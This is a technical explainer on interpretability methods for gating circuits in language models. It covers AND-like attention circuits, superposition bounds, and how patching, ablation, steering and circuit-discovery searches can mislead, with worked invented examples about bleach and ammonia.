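2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. At the end of the string, its query is a positive constant. The head therefore finds the position with the opening mark and copies the type forward, and the sign of what it copies determines which mark the model predicts.

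This step is conditional, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the string ends 21 tokens into the text, the detector gives the opening mark a score of 5, and every other position scores 0. The mark then receives $e^5/(e^5+20)$, or 88%, of the head's attention weight, so a type signal of 1 arrives as 0.88. Without the detector, all 21 positions score 0, the mark receives 5% of the weight, and the same type signal arrives as 0.05. With the detector but no type signal, nothing arrives. This is nearly the pattern of AND, although no neuron computes it. In ordinary code the same token produces both signals, so only an intervention on one of them reveals the pattern.

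The ablations support the circuit. Across the tasks, the model could still do the task when Gao and colleagues fixed every node outside a circuit at its average, but its performance fell severely when they fixed only the circuit's nodes. The query varied slightly in the full model, so they also tested holding it constant. On all of the training text, this raised the error by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting the query to zero.

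The paper claims only that the model closes strings this way on the task it studied. The circuit as drawn would also give weight to the opening quotation mark of an earlier string, which might be of the other kind, so the model presumably needs something more to close strings in ordinary code.

A second circuit from the same study puts the condition in the query. Its task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text so far, so the result is larger inside nested lists. The next head uses this average as its query. It also has an attention sink, a fixed extra term in the sum that divides the weights, which lets the head give almost no weight to any position. If $c$ is the sink's score and only one position matters, that position receives

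$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+e^{c}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,c-s}}$$

which is 2% when the score $s$ is 4 below the sink and 98% when it is 4 above. The head is therefore nearly silent in a flat list and active in a nested one, much like a neuron with a threshold.

This account predicted mistakes that nobody had looked for. Because the average falls as the text grows, the model should treat a very long nested list as flat, and it did. An unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list should raise the average, and adding one made the model close two brackets. These correct predictions are better evidence than a tidy diagram, because a wrong account would have been unlikely to produce them. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they may average in the same way.

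It is less clear how much these circuits show about ordinary models. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because they seemed simple, and the string circuit is unusually isolated. Its two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283, and its simplified diagram leaves out other components with another 1,217. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. The researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

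One experiment links a sparse model to a dense one more directly. A sparse model was trained to match the computations of an existing 4-layer dense model, along with linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. Changing the quote type in the sparse model from double to single, and translating that change into the dense model, sharply raised the dense model's probability of predicting a single quotation mark. The dense model evidently holds the quote type in a form that its later layers use. The experiment doesn't show that the dense model has the same two neurons or the same head. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role individually, which is not true of dense models. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier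 to understand than ordinary training does.

### Many combinations on few neurons

Dense models can save neurons by sharing them among pairs of concepts. Giving each pair of a thousand concepts its own AND neuron would take 499,500 neurons. Because only a few concepts are present in any one text, a network can compute the same pairs with far fewer.

A ReLU neuron that adds up bleach, ammonia and Paris, with a bias of −1, is active whenever any two of the three are present, so on its own it can't distinguish a dangerous mixture from a request about bleach in Paris. A second neuron does the same for bleach, ammonia and chess. If only two concepts are present at once, the neurons' average output is 1 for bleach and ammonia, and at most 0.5 for any other pair.

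Hänni and colleagues build a large version of this. Each neuron adds up a random selection of the concepts, again with a bias of −1. To find out whether a particular pair is present, one averages all the neurons whose selections include both members. Suppose there are 1,000 concepts and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron includes each concept with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons then include both bleach and ammonia. If exactly two concepts are present in the text, the average over those 100 neurons is

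- 1 if the two are bleach and ammonia;
- about 0.1 if one of them is bleach or ammonia and the other is something else, because a tenth of the neurons happen to include the other concept too;
- about 0.01 if both are something else.

A threshold of 0.5 separates the cases, so 10,000 neurons can compute what would otherwise take 499,500. However, this creates interference, which grows with the number of concepts present. If bleach appears with five unrelated concepts, each of them adds about 0.1 to the average for "bleach and ammonia", which then reaches 0.5 without any ammonia.

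This network computes every AND correctly under the stated conditions, even though each neuron is polysemantic, responding to about 100 unrelated concepts. The unit that combines bleach and ammonia is a direction, the average over 100 neurons, rather than a single neuron. Each of those neurons also helps compute the AND of thousands of other pairs.

Published results on how far this sharing can go address different versions of the question, and their assumptions matter more than one would guess from the formulas. In the table, $m$ is the number of input concepts, $m'$ is the number of outputs, and "order of" leaves out constant factors, which may be large.

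| Task | Neurons | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Store which of $m'$ concepts are present | order of $\log m'$ | few concepts present at once; nothing new to compute |
| Compute the AND of every pair, each input on its own unit | order of $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ | fixed number of concepts present; error up to $\varepsilon$ |
| The same, with the inputs in superposition | order of $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$, times powers of $\log m$ | as above; input directions chosen to suit the task |
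| Compute any given list of $m'$ ANDs | at least order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$; order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ is enough | at most two concepts present; fixed depth; fixed precision for each weight |

The second and third rows come from Hänni and colleagues, and the last from Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. The lower bound comes from a counting argument. A single network design must be able to compute any list of $m'$ ANDs, in any order, with only its weights changing. There are at least $m'!$ such lists, so specifying one takes on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits, which the weights must hold. A layer of $n$ neurons with $n$ inputs has $n^2$ weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, $n^2$ must be at least on the order of $m' \log m'$. For a million ANDs, this is roughly 4,500 neurons, ignoring the constant factor. Just storing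 a million concepts would take only about 20 neurons, again up to a constant factor. Adler and Shavit also give a network that nearly reaches the bound, with on the order of $m'\log^2 m'$ weights. Its outputs are exact, so layers of this kind can be stacked without errors building up.

The third and fourth rows are consistent because they describe different tasks. The AND of every pair is about $m^2/2$ outputs, for which the lower bound would be roughly $m$ neurons, yet $\sqrt m$ appear to suffice. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this theory, explains that "every pair" is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The survey also warns against taking the formulas as practical estimates. For a million concepts, $\log^8 m$ (using base 2) is about 25 billion, which is fewer than the 500 billion pairs but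 still a large network.

### What small trained networks do

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may find others. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons and exactly 3 inputs present at a time. Every neuron took input from all 100 concepts, and its weights had two values, one positive and one negative, in no apparent pattern. The networks therefore did not learn the random selections of Hänni and colleagues, in which most weights are zero.

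For a given pair A and B there are then four kinds of neuron. With typical weights of 0.1 and −0.25, a bias of 0.05, and no other inputs present, their activations are as follows:

| Weights for A and B | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
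| 4 × (first + fourth − second − third) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

None of the four kinds of neuron computes AND. The first is additive, the second is roughly "A unless B", the third is "B unless A", and the fourth is active only when both A and B are absent. The next layer computes AND by adding and subtracting their outputs, averaging over hundreds of neurons to reduce the noise from other inputs. Labelling the neurons one at a time would therefore give a correct rule for each neuron, but none of those rules would describe what the network computes. With different weights, the next layer can use the same neurons to compute OR, exclusive-or or any other rule for two inputs.

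The networks kept this dense arrangement even when there were enough neurons for each pair to have its own. Newgas suggests they did so because averaging over more neurons reduces error and because weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favours spreading a computation out. The arrangement broke down once about 10 of the 100 inputs were present together. Some networks, especially those with few neurons, then used an additive rule instead, in which each member of the pair contributed about 0.4.

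Other small networks are organised differently. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) studies networks trained on Boolean formulas, mostly with a single hidden layer, and finds that each feature is represented by a particular set of neurons, called its code. Adler and Shavit regard this as a trained version of one of their techniques, which sends the inputs of each AND to a set of neurons assigned to that output, although the sets overlap. How a network is organised may depend on the task. Newgas's task required combining every pair of inputs, so no input had a limited set of partners.

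It also depends on what training penalises. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. At first, the network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Later work traced this advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs in the task, and the advantage disappeared without the mixing. When researchers penalised the square of the error, the network handled half the inputs well and ignored the rest. When they penalised the fourth power, which makes large errors much more costly, it handled all 100, using 5 to 7 neurons for each input. These networks computed functions of single inputs rather than combinations, but the experiments show how easily a toy result can depend on a detail of the set-up.

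The most troublesome result for studying real models is that even an untrained layer can contain combinations of its inputs. Hänni and colleagues prove that, when few inputs are present, one can read off the AND of any two from a suitable weighted sum of the neurons in a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights. Newgas found something similar in practice. When he left the first layer at random values and trained only the next one, the pattern of weights came out much the same. So a probe that finds "bleach and ammonia" in an MLP layer's activations doesn't show that the model has learned to combine them, because the layer would probably contain that information without training.

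### A conditional circuit built by hand

One way to show that later layers can act on a conditional signal is to put one in. Kalajdzievski (2025), in *The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation*, adds a small circuit of the form "if concept P is present, produce behaviour Q" to an already trained language model. At one layer it adds

$$q\,\sigma(p \cdot h - b)$$

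to the residual stream. Here $h$ is a vector of activations in an attention layer, and $\sigma$ is 1 if its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. The vector $p$ detects the condition, $b$ is the threshold, and $q$ is the push towards the behaviour.

To make a model refuse harmful requests, for example, Kalajdzievski collects harmful and harmless prompts and averages the activations at the last token of each group. He gets the vector $p$ by removing from the harmful average the part that points along the harmless average. The threshold is the value that best separates the two groups. For $q$, he takes the average activation when the model refuses, subtracts the average when it fails to refuse a harmful request, and adjusts the strength of the result. The method doesn't require retraining the model. He also used it to flag made-up answers, to make the model decline questions that the given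 text can't answer, and to make it reason step by step on mathematics problems. He reports significant gains from only 100 training examples. On the unanswerable questions, ordinary fine-tuning needed at least ten times as many for comparable results.

Because the detector and the push are separate, one can trace failures to one or the other. If the detector catches 90% of harmful requests and the push then produces a refusal 95% of the time, the circuit accounts for refusals on 85.5% of those requests. Any other refusals come from requests that the detector missed but the original model refused anyway.

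Each of these circuits has only one condition, so none is a full gating sub-circuit. Kalajdzievski points out that "not" and "if-then" are enough to build any logical formula, so one could in principle chain such circuits into an AND or a veto. The simple circuits work, which shows that applying a threshold to one direction and then adding a vector along another is enough to make behaviour conditional. It doesn't show that models learn such circuits in training, since here a person chose the condition, the threshold and the behaviour. Kalajdzievski also tested a version with no threshold, which adds $q$ in proportion to $p \cdot h$, and it performed just as well. So even when a circuit is built by hand, one can't tell from the model's behaviour on these tasks whether the circuit uses a threshold or a proportional response.

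## How to test that the inputs cause the decision

Behaviour alone can't settle how a model reaches a decision, so a test of a gating sub-circuit has to intervene inside the model. An invented model shows what each kind of test can establish. It has a feature for bleach, with activation $a$, and a feature for ammonia, with activation $b$. Each is 0 or 1, and the combining unit is the AND neuron described earlier, $c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. The log-odds that the model warns the user are

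$$L = -4 + 0.5a + 0.5b + 6c$$

Each cleaner makes a warning slightly more likely by itself, and the combining unit adds 6 to $L$ when both are present. $L$ is therefore −4 with neither cleaner, −3.5 with one and 3 with both.

### Testing one input at a time

The simplest test is to change the prompt. A researcher asks for an advertisement for cleaning "with bleach and ammonia", then for one "with bleach and a sponge", and $L$ falls from 3 to −3.5. A model that had memorised the stock phrase could give the same two values. The prompts also differ in ways unrelated to toxic gas. For example, ammonia is a liquid here and a sponge is not. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that such comparisons only trace what differs between the prompts. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in "Angela Merkel is the leader of" can locate the parts of a model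 that deal with the person, but not the parts that determine that the answer is a country. Trying several replacements for ammonia makes it less likely that an irrelevant difference explains the result.

Ablation leaves the text unchanged. The researcher runs the prompt with both cleaners and sets the ammonia feature $b$ to 0. The combining unit turns off and $L$ again falls from 3 to −3.5. A model that relied on the stock phrase would still warn, so this result shows that the ammonia feature is necessary for the warning on this prompt. It doesn't show that the feature's effect depends on bleach, because ablation would give the same numbers if $L$ started at −10 and each feature added 6.5 on its own.

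Patching can also run in the other direction. The researcher starts from "with soap and a sponge", where $L$ is −4, and copies in the ammonia feature's activation from the original run. $L$ rises only to −3.5. Ammonia can be necessary for the warning without being sufficient, but someone who ran only this test would probably discard it as unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda call removing a clean activation "noising" and restoring it into a corrupted run "denoising", and they stress that the two are not symmetric.

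Restoring the combining unit instead of an input raises $L$ from −4 to 2, because the unit's activation already contains the result of combining the two concepts. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example, an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring only the neuron that combines the two words recovers the answer, so a search by restoration finds that neuron and misses the attention head that brought it the word "Nobel".

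Steering can test whether an input concept produces the decision when the text doesn't mention that concept. On the prompt with bleach and a sponge, raising $b$ from 0 to 1 takes $L$ from −3.5 to 3, and the model warns about a mixture that isn't in the prompt. This is better evidence than ablation because many more kinds of damage can stop a warning than can produce one.

The steering strength matters because one input at double strength can turn on an AND neuron by itself. With $b$ at 2 and no bleach, $L$ reaches 3, so the rule looks like OR. The remedy is to measure how active the feature is on real texts about ammonia, steer within that range, and report the effect at several strengths.

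### Setting both inputs

None of these tests measures how the effect of ammonia depends on bleach. To measure that, the researcher runs one prompt four times, once for each combination of the two features being on or off. The table gives the results for the invented model and for two others that have the same $L$ as it does when both features are off and when both are on.

| Model | Neither | One cleaner | Both | Drop on removing one | Gain on restoring one | Interaction |
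|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −4 | −3.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Additive | −4 | −0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| OR | −4 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 6.5 | −6 |

The interaction contrast equals the drop minus the gain. Removing ammonia measures its effect when bleach is present, and restoring it measures its effect when bleach is absent, so each covers half of the two-by-two design. In the AND model, the contrast of 6 is the combining unit's contribution and excludes the 0.5 that each cleaner adds by itself.

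A test should set both features in every run, because only removing them can make a chain such as Dallas to Texas to Austin look like AND. Holding Texas on while Dallas is off lowers the contrast from 1 to 0.

Published contrasts can be ambiguous in this way. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to fill in the missing name in the sentence about Mary and John. Some early heads detect that a name is repeated or pass on where it occurred, and some later heads use this information to suppress the repeated name. The contrast was positive for all 36 pairs of an early and a later head, ranging from 0.004 to 0.503 (the paper uses the opposite sign for pairs). The researchers removed the early heads without holding the later ones fixed, and interpret the result as showing that the later heads depend on the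 early ones. A chain would explain the result as well as an AND rule over two separate inputs would.

The researcher should also measure the combining unit's activation, $c$, in the four runs, where it should be 0, 0, 0 and 1. To test whether the effect passes through that unit, the researcher can do another run with $b$ still set to 0 but $c$ restored to 1. $L$ then rises from −3.5 to 2.5, so the unit accounts for 6 points of the 6.5-point drop in $L$, and the remaining 0.5 reaches $L$ by another path. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach on a larger scale, keeping an intervention active while replacing later activations with their values from an undisturbed run.

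### Why removing and restoring find different connections

Chen and colleagues generalized this asymmetry to circuit searches. Their result follows from the truth tables. A search by removal starts with both inputs and removes one, while a search by restoration starts with neither and restores one.

| Rule | Output after removing one input | Output after restoring one input | Which search finds both inputs |
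|---|---|---|---|
| AND | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 0 | removal |
| OR | stays at 1 | rises from 0 to 1 | restoration |
| Additive | falls from 1 to 0.5 | rises from 0 to 0.5 | both |

Most methods of finding circuits use removal, so they tend to miss inputs to OR gates. A greedy search tries removing connections one at a time and leaves out those whose removal does no harm. At an OR gate, it discards the first input it tries, then keeps the second because that input is now necessary. A method that learns which connections to keep, with a penalty for each one, also ends up with a single input. Methods that estimate effects from gradients miss both inputs, because they evaluate each one while the other is still in place. Methods that use restoration instead miss inputs to AND gates in the same way. Chen and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a one-layer toy transformer with two attention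 heads.

Gradient estimates have a related problem wherever a network multiplies activations. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two activations, both equal to $x$, whose product is the output. Adding $\delta_1$ to one changes the output by $x\delta_1$, and adding $\delta_2$ to the other changes it by $x\delta_2$. Adding both changes it by $x\delta_1 + x\delta_2 + \delta_1\delta_2$, but the gradient estimate leaves out the last term. If $x$ is 0, that term is the entire effect, so the estimate is zero for each activation even though changing both changes the output. Recalculating the estimates after making one of the changes recovers the missing term.

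Chen and colleagues propose running both searches. They classify connections found only by removal as AND, those found only by restoration as OR, and those found by both as additive. They tested this in GPT-2 small on three tasks: the one with names, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and choosing "themselves" after "Many girls insulted". Among circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections, deleting one found by the combined search generally damaged the model's performance more than deleting one of the same size found by removal alone. This suggests that the combined search missed fewer of the alternative routes.

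The combined search also gave more consistent circuits. Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which two runs disagreed. For circuits of 5,000 connections on the names task, the combined search had fewer disagreements than removal alone, by an average of 127 for the greedy method, 510 for the learned method and 14.5 for the gradient method. The gradient method had less room to improve because it always leaves out OR gates, instead of picking one of their inputs by chance.

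Chen and colleagues acknowledge that circuits from the combined search and from removal alone did not differ significantly overall in how well they reproduced the model's output, although the combined search did better with the gradient method.

Their gate labels deserve some caution. A connection is labelled OR partly because removing it had little effect, so removing one OR connection later should also do little damage. The much greater damage from removing two is better evidence. The labels also depend on a cut-off. In the invented AND model, restoring ammonia raises $L$ by 0.5, so a sensitive enough search would label the connection additive. Chen and colleagues try to limit such errors by giving the two circuits equal numbers of connections.

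The three labels also do not cover every rule. With exclusive-or, removing either input when both are present changes the output from 0 to 1, and so does restoring either when neither is present. Both searches therefore find both inputs and label them additive. With "A unless B", removal finds only B and restoration finds only A, so the two connections of a single veto get different labels. Recording the output for all four combinations of inputs avoids these mistakes.

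Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how much the effects of restoring and removing individual heads differ in GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, in which the corrupted prompt had unrelated names and no repetition. Restoring head 9 in layer 9, which copies the correct name to the output, increased the logit difference between the two names by 2.575, the most of any of the 144 heads. Removing it reduced the difference by only 0.294, which put it in twelfth place. Nine heads that detect the repetition or pass on where it occurred all ranked in the top 26 by removal, but only one of them did by restoration.

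The choice of corrupted prompt affects how closely the rankings by removal and by restoration agree. Their correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was as low as 0.15. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in the prompt, so it can't be used to measure what detecting the repetition contributes. A minimal change helps isolate a concept only if it removes that concept.

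### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which described the GPT-2 circuit for names, introduced three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the performance after a researcher replaces every activation outside $C$.

- **Faithfulness:** $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$.
- **Completeness:** for every set $K$ of the circuit's parts, removing $K$ from the circuit and from the full model leaves them with similar performance.
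- **Minimality:** for every part $v$ of the circuit, there is some set $K$ of other parts such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ makes a large difference.

Faithfulness is not enough, because a circuit can be nearly faithful but badly incomplete. In the OR model from the earlier table, a circuit with only the ammonia input and the combining unit gives an $L$ of 2.5, close to the full model's 3. But when the researcher removes ammonia from both, the circuit's $L$ falls to −4, while the full model's falls only to 2.5 because it still has the bleach input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through an exact version, in which the circuit with only the first input, the circuit with only the second and the circuit with both are all perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the one with both inputs and leaves a tie between the other two. Intervening on single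 components instead favours the circuit with both, because only that circuit responds as the model does.

A full completeness check is rarely possible, since a circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) instead removes the whole circuit and checks how well the rest of the model does the task, as do Chen and colleagues. This test is weaker for AND gates. In the invented AND model, removing only the bleach input lowers $L$ to −3.5, so a circuit that left out ammonia would still pass. Chen and colleagues show more generally that the smallest circuit that passes the faithfulness test needs only one input from each OR gate, and the smallest that passes this completeness test needs only one from each AND gate.

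A faithfulness score also needs a baseline. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the full model's average margin on one kind of label was 0.55. A circuit of 79 attention heads fell short of that by 0.28. A random set of about the same size from the same layers fell short by 0.65, barely better than the 0.69 shortfall with no heads. The circuit therefore contains much, but not all, of what matters. A larger set of 189 heads exceeded the full model's margin, so it also failed to reproduce the model's behavior.

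Circuits can outperform the full model because some components make the correct answer less likely. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that replacing the 26 heads of the names circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit's heads have been replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda regard judging a circuit when such components are present as an unsolved problem. KL divergence penalises deviations in either direction, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

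A circuit's faithfulness score can also depend on the wording of the test sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-2 circuits for the names task on variants of the sentences used to find them, and the same circuit could get quite different scores when only the order of the names changed.

### What "smallest circuit" can mean

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a small network to distinguish four meanings of "minimal". The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. Component 1 carries $x_2$, components 2 and 3 each carry $x_1$, components 4 and 5 each carry the exclusive-or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and component 6 is always 0. The output is the exclusive-or of all six. The exclusive-or of any value with itself is 0, so components 2 and 3 cancel, as do 4 and 5, and the output is $x_2$.

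| Faithful circuit | Sense in which it is minimal | What a smaller search would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| All six components | Quasi-minimal: removing some component breaks it | Component 6 is unnecessary |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Locally minimal: removing any single component breaks it | Removing 2 and 3 together does no harm |
| 2 and 4 | Subset-minimal: no smaller part of it works | A different circuit has only one component |
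| 1 | Cardinally minimal: no faithful circuit has fewer components | Nothing |

(For the weakest sense, the paper uses components 1 to 5, but removing any one of those breaks the output, so that circuit is locally minimal as well.)

The last two circuits share no components. One copies $x_2$, and the other recovers it from $x_1$ and an exclusive-or. Both give the correct output for every input, so a researcher who reports "the minimal circuit" could be describing either mechanism. Neither circuit is complete, because the full network uses both.

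A greedy search that removes one component at a time guarantees only local minimality. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass of this search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful. That condition fails in the exclusive-or network, where adding component 2 to component 1 makes the circuit unfaithful. It holds if faithfulness is required across a whole range of inputs and a sufficiently wide range of replacement activations.

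Their method can prove faithfulness in this strict sense. It joins a copy of the circuit to the full network, and verification software checks that their outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a small region, not just for a sample. On a network of 31 neurons that recognises handwritten digits, only 19% of the circuits from an ordinary sampling-based search met this standard. All the circuits from the verified search met it, but they averaged 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6, and each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

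The other three networks also process images, and the largest has 72 components at the level of detail studied. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, not counting its neurons, and Hadad and colleagues list transformers as a major challenge for verification. Researchers still have to rely on samples for language models.

### Comparing the network with a Boolean model

A more systematic test is to write the proposed rule as a small Boolean model and check that the network responds to interventions in the same way. The Boolean model here has variables $A$ for bleach, $B$ for ammonia, and $C$, which is 1 if both $A$ and $B$ are 1, and it outputs a warning if $C$ is 1. The researcher matches $A$ to the bleach feature, $B$ to the ammonia feature, and $C$ to the combining unit.

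The test uses interchange interventions, which *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) credits to Geiger and colleagues. The researcher patches activations from a source prompt into a base prompt, makes the corresponding swap in the Boolean model, and compares the outcomes.

| Base prompt | Source prompt | Swapped | Boolean model | $L$ in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
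| bleach, sponge | soap, ammonia | $B$ | warns | 3 |
| soap, sponge | soap, ammonia | $B$ | does not warn | −3.5 |
| bleach, ammonia | soap, sponge | $A$ | does not warn | −3.5 |
| soap, sponge | bleach, ammonia | $C$ | warns | 2 |

The Boolean model is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree on every such swap, including swaps of several variables at once. In practice, researchers report the percentage of swaps on which the model and network agree. This test includes the two-by-two design, because swapping $A$ and $B$ together produces all four combinations. It also tests the combining unit and uses only activations that occur on real prompts.

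A high percentage can still be misleading. Suppose the ammonia feature does nothing and the network relies on the stock phrase. Four base prompts and four source prompts give 16 ways to swap $B$. The Boolean model predicts a change only if the base prompt mentions bleach and the two prompts differ on ammonia, which happens in 4 of the 16. In the other 12, the outcome stays the same, as predicted, so the feature scores 75% despite having no effect. Researchers should therefore report results for swaps that should change the outcome separately from results for those that should not.

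Heimersheim and Nanda describe a stricter variant, close to a method called causal scrubbing, in which even the important activations come from other prompts. The researcher would take the bleach activation from a prompt without ammonia and the ammonia activation from a prompt without bleach, and insert both into the soap-and-sponge run. If the language model outputs a warning, neither activation needed to contain information about the other cleaner. Even if the results agree perfectly with the proposed Boolean model, a different Boolean model might fit them equally well.

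### Faults in the interventions

An ablation may replace an activation with a value that never occurs when the model runs normally. Setting a feature to zero is reasonable if the feature is zero when its concept is absent, but many neurons have no such resting value. Replacing an activation with its average can cause the same problem. If half of the prompts mention ammonia, the average of $b$ is 0.5, a value that no prompt produces. Using it in the run with both cleaners gives an $L$ of −0.25, so $L$ drops by 3.25 instead of 6.5.

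This choice can matter a lot. In Hadad and colleagues' image networks, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeros, and 33% to 63% of those found with averages, stayed within tolerance across a continuous range of replacement activations that the network can produce. Activations from a matched prompt are usually the better choice. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, suggests zeros only when no matched prompt is available. But even a realistic activation can create an unrealistic combination, for instance when the bleach feature is off while other parts of the model still respond to the word "bleach". It therefore helps to repeat the test with several source prompts and more than one kind of replacement.

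Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components restored about 70% of the effect lost to an ablation. If the same happened with the combining unit, which contributes 6 to $L$, removing it would lower $L$ by only 1.8. One remedy is to hold the later components at their original activations, so that they cannot compensate, and compare the result with an ordinary run. Another is to remove the suspected backup as well.

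Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the effect of removing backup heads in GPT-2 small, with and without the main name-copying heads in place. Removing one backup head lowered the logit difference by 0.05 when the main heads were present and by 0.31 when they had been removed. Another head went from hurting performance by 0.36 to helping by 0.24 once the main heads were gone. But three other heads that earlier work had labelled as backups had about the same effect either way, so the label alone doesn't show that a head compensates for missing ones.

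Finally, any intervention of the same size might have a similar effect. On the prompt with bleach and a sponge, $L$ is −3.5. An intervention that merely disrupted the model, leaving it as likely to warn as not, would raise $L$ to 0, which is more than half of the 6.5 increase expected from ammonia. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the scores of the two answers separately, because the difference between them can rise when the incorrect answer's score falls.

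As a control, *Task Context Shapes Component Roles* shuffles the numbers in the steering vector and flips their signs at random, which keeps the vector's size but not its direction. It then subtracts the average effect of these scrambled vectors from the effect of the original. If steering ammonia raised $L$ by 6.5 and the scrambled vectors raised it by 1.5 on average, the adjusted effect would be 5. A random direction may be an easy control to beat, since later layers may not use it at all. Steering a feature for an unrelated concept, such as lemons, by the same amount is a harder test.

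### What a convincing report should contain

- The proposed rule, the scale on which it should hold, and predictions made before the tests.
- All four combinations of the two inputs, with both inputs set in every run, measured at the combining unit and at the output.
- The result of restoring the combining unit while one of its inputs is off.
- Steering at strengths that occur on real texts, compared with scrambled pushes and unrelated features of the same size.
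- Results for more than one kind of replacement activation, and with later layers both free to respond and held fixed.
- Faithfulness and completeness compared with random circuits of the same size, and the sense in which the circuit is minimal.
- Tests on prompts and wordings that played no part in finding the circuit.

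## Finding sub-circuits among learned features

A four-run test switches a pair of input features on and off, but a language model has far too many pairs to test them all. The cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues report in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that only 235 of them are active at an average token. Even so, a 20-token prompt would have about 4,700 active features, which form about 11 million pairs. Researchers therefore start with an estimate of every feature's effect that takes little compute, then intervene only on the features that score highest.

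### Attribution scores

Suppose a feature has activation $z$ on one prompt and $z'$ on another, and $m$ is some measure of the output, such as the log-odds of a warning. The exact effect of patching the feature is

$$E = m(\text{first prompt, with } z' \text{ in place of } z) - m(\text{first prompt})$$

Measuring this takes a separate run of the model for every feature. Attribution patching estimates it from the gradient, the slope of $m$ with respect to the feature on the first prompt:

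$$E \approx (z'-z)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every feature at once. If there is no second prompt, one sets $z'$ to 0, and the score is the negative of the gradient times the activation.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from $z$ to $z'$. It doesn't if a neuron crosses its threshold in between. Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the slope at $N$ points along the way:

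$$E \approx (z'-z)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\bigg|_{\,z' + \frac{k}{N}(z - z')}$$

The invented model of bleach and ammonia, $L = -4 + 0.5a + 0.5b + 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, shows how much this can matter. The table uses ten points.

| Change in the ammonia feature | Gradient estimate | Integrated gradients | Actual change in $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0, with bleach at 0.5 | −6.5 | −2.9 | −3.5 |
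| From 0 to 1, with bleach at 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The second row shows the more serious problem for finding gates. While the combining unit is off, its slope is zero, so the gradient assigns no effect to an input that would turn it on. Integrated gradients fixes this, but both it and actual patching miss the interaction if the prompt doesn't mention bleach.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found that the plain gradient was accurate for most sparse autoencoder features but gave values that were too small in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients did much better there, but they require more computation, which grows with $N$ and with the number of layers that must be processed one after another.

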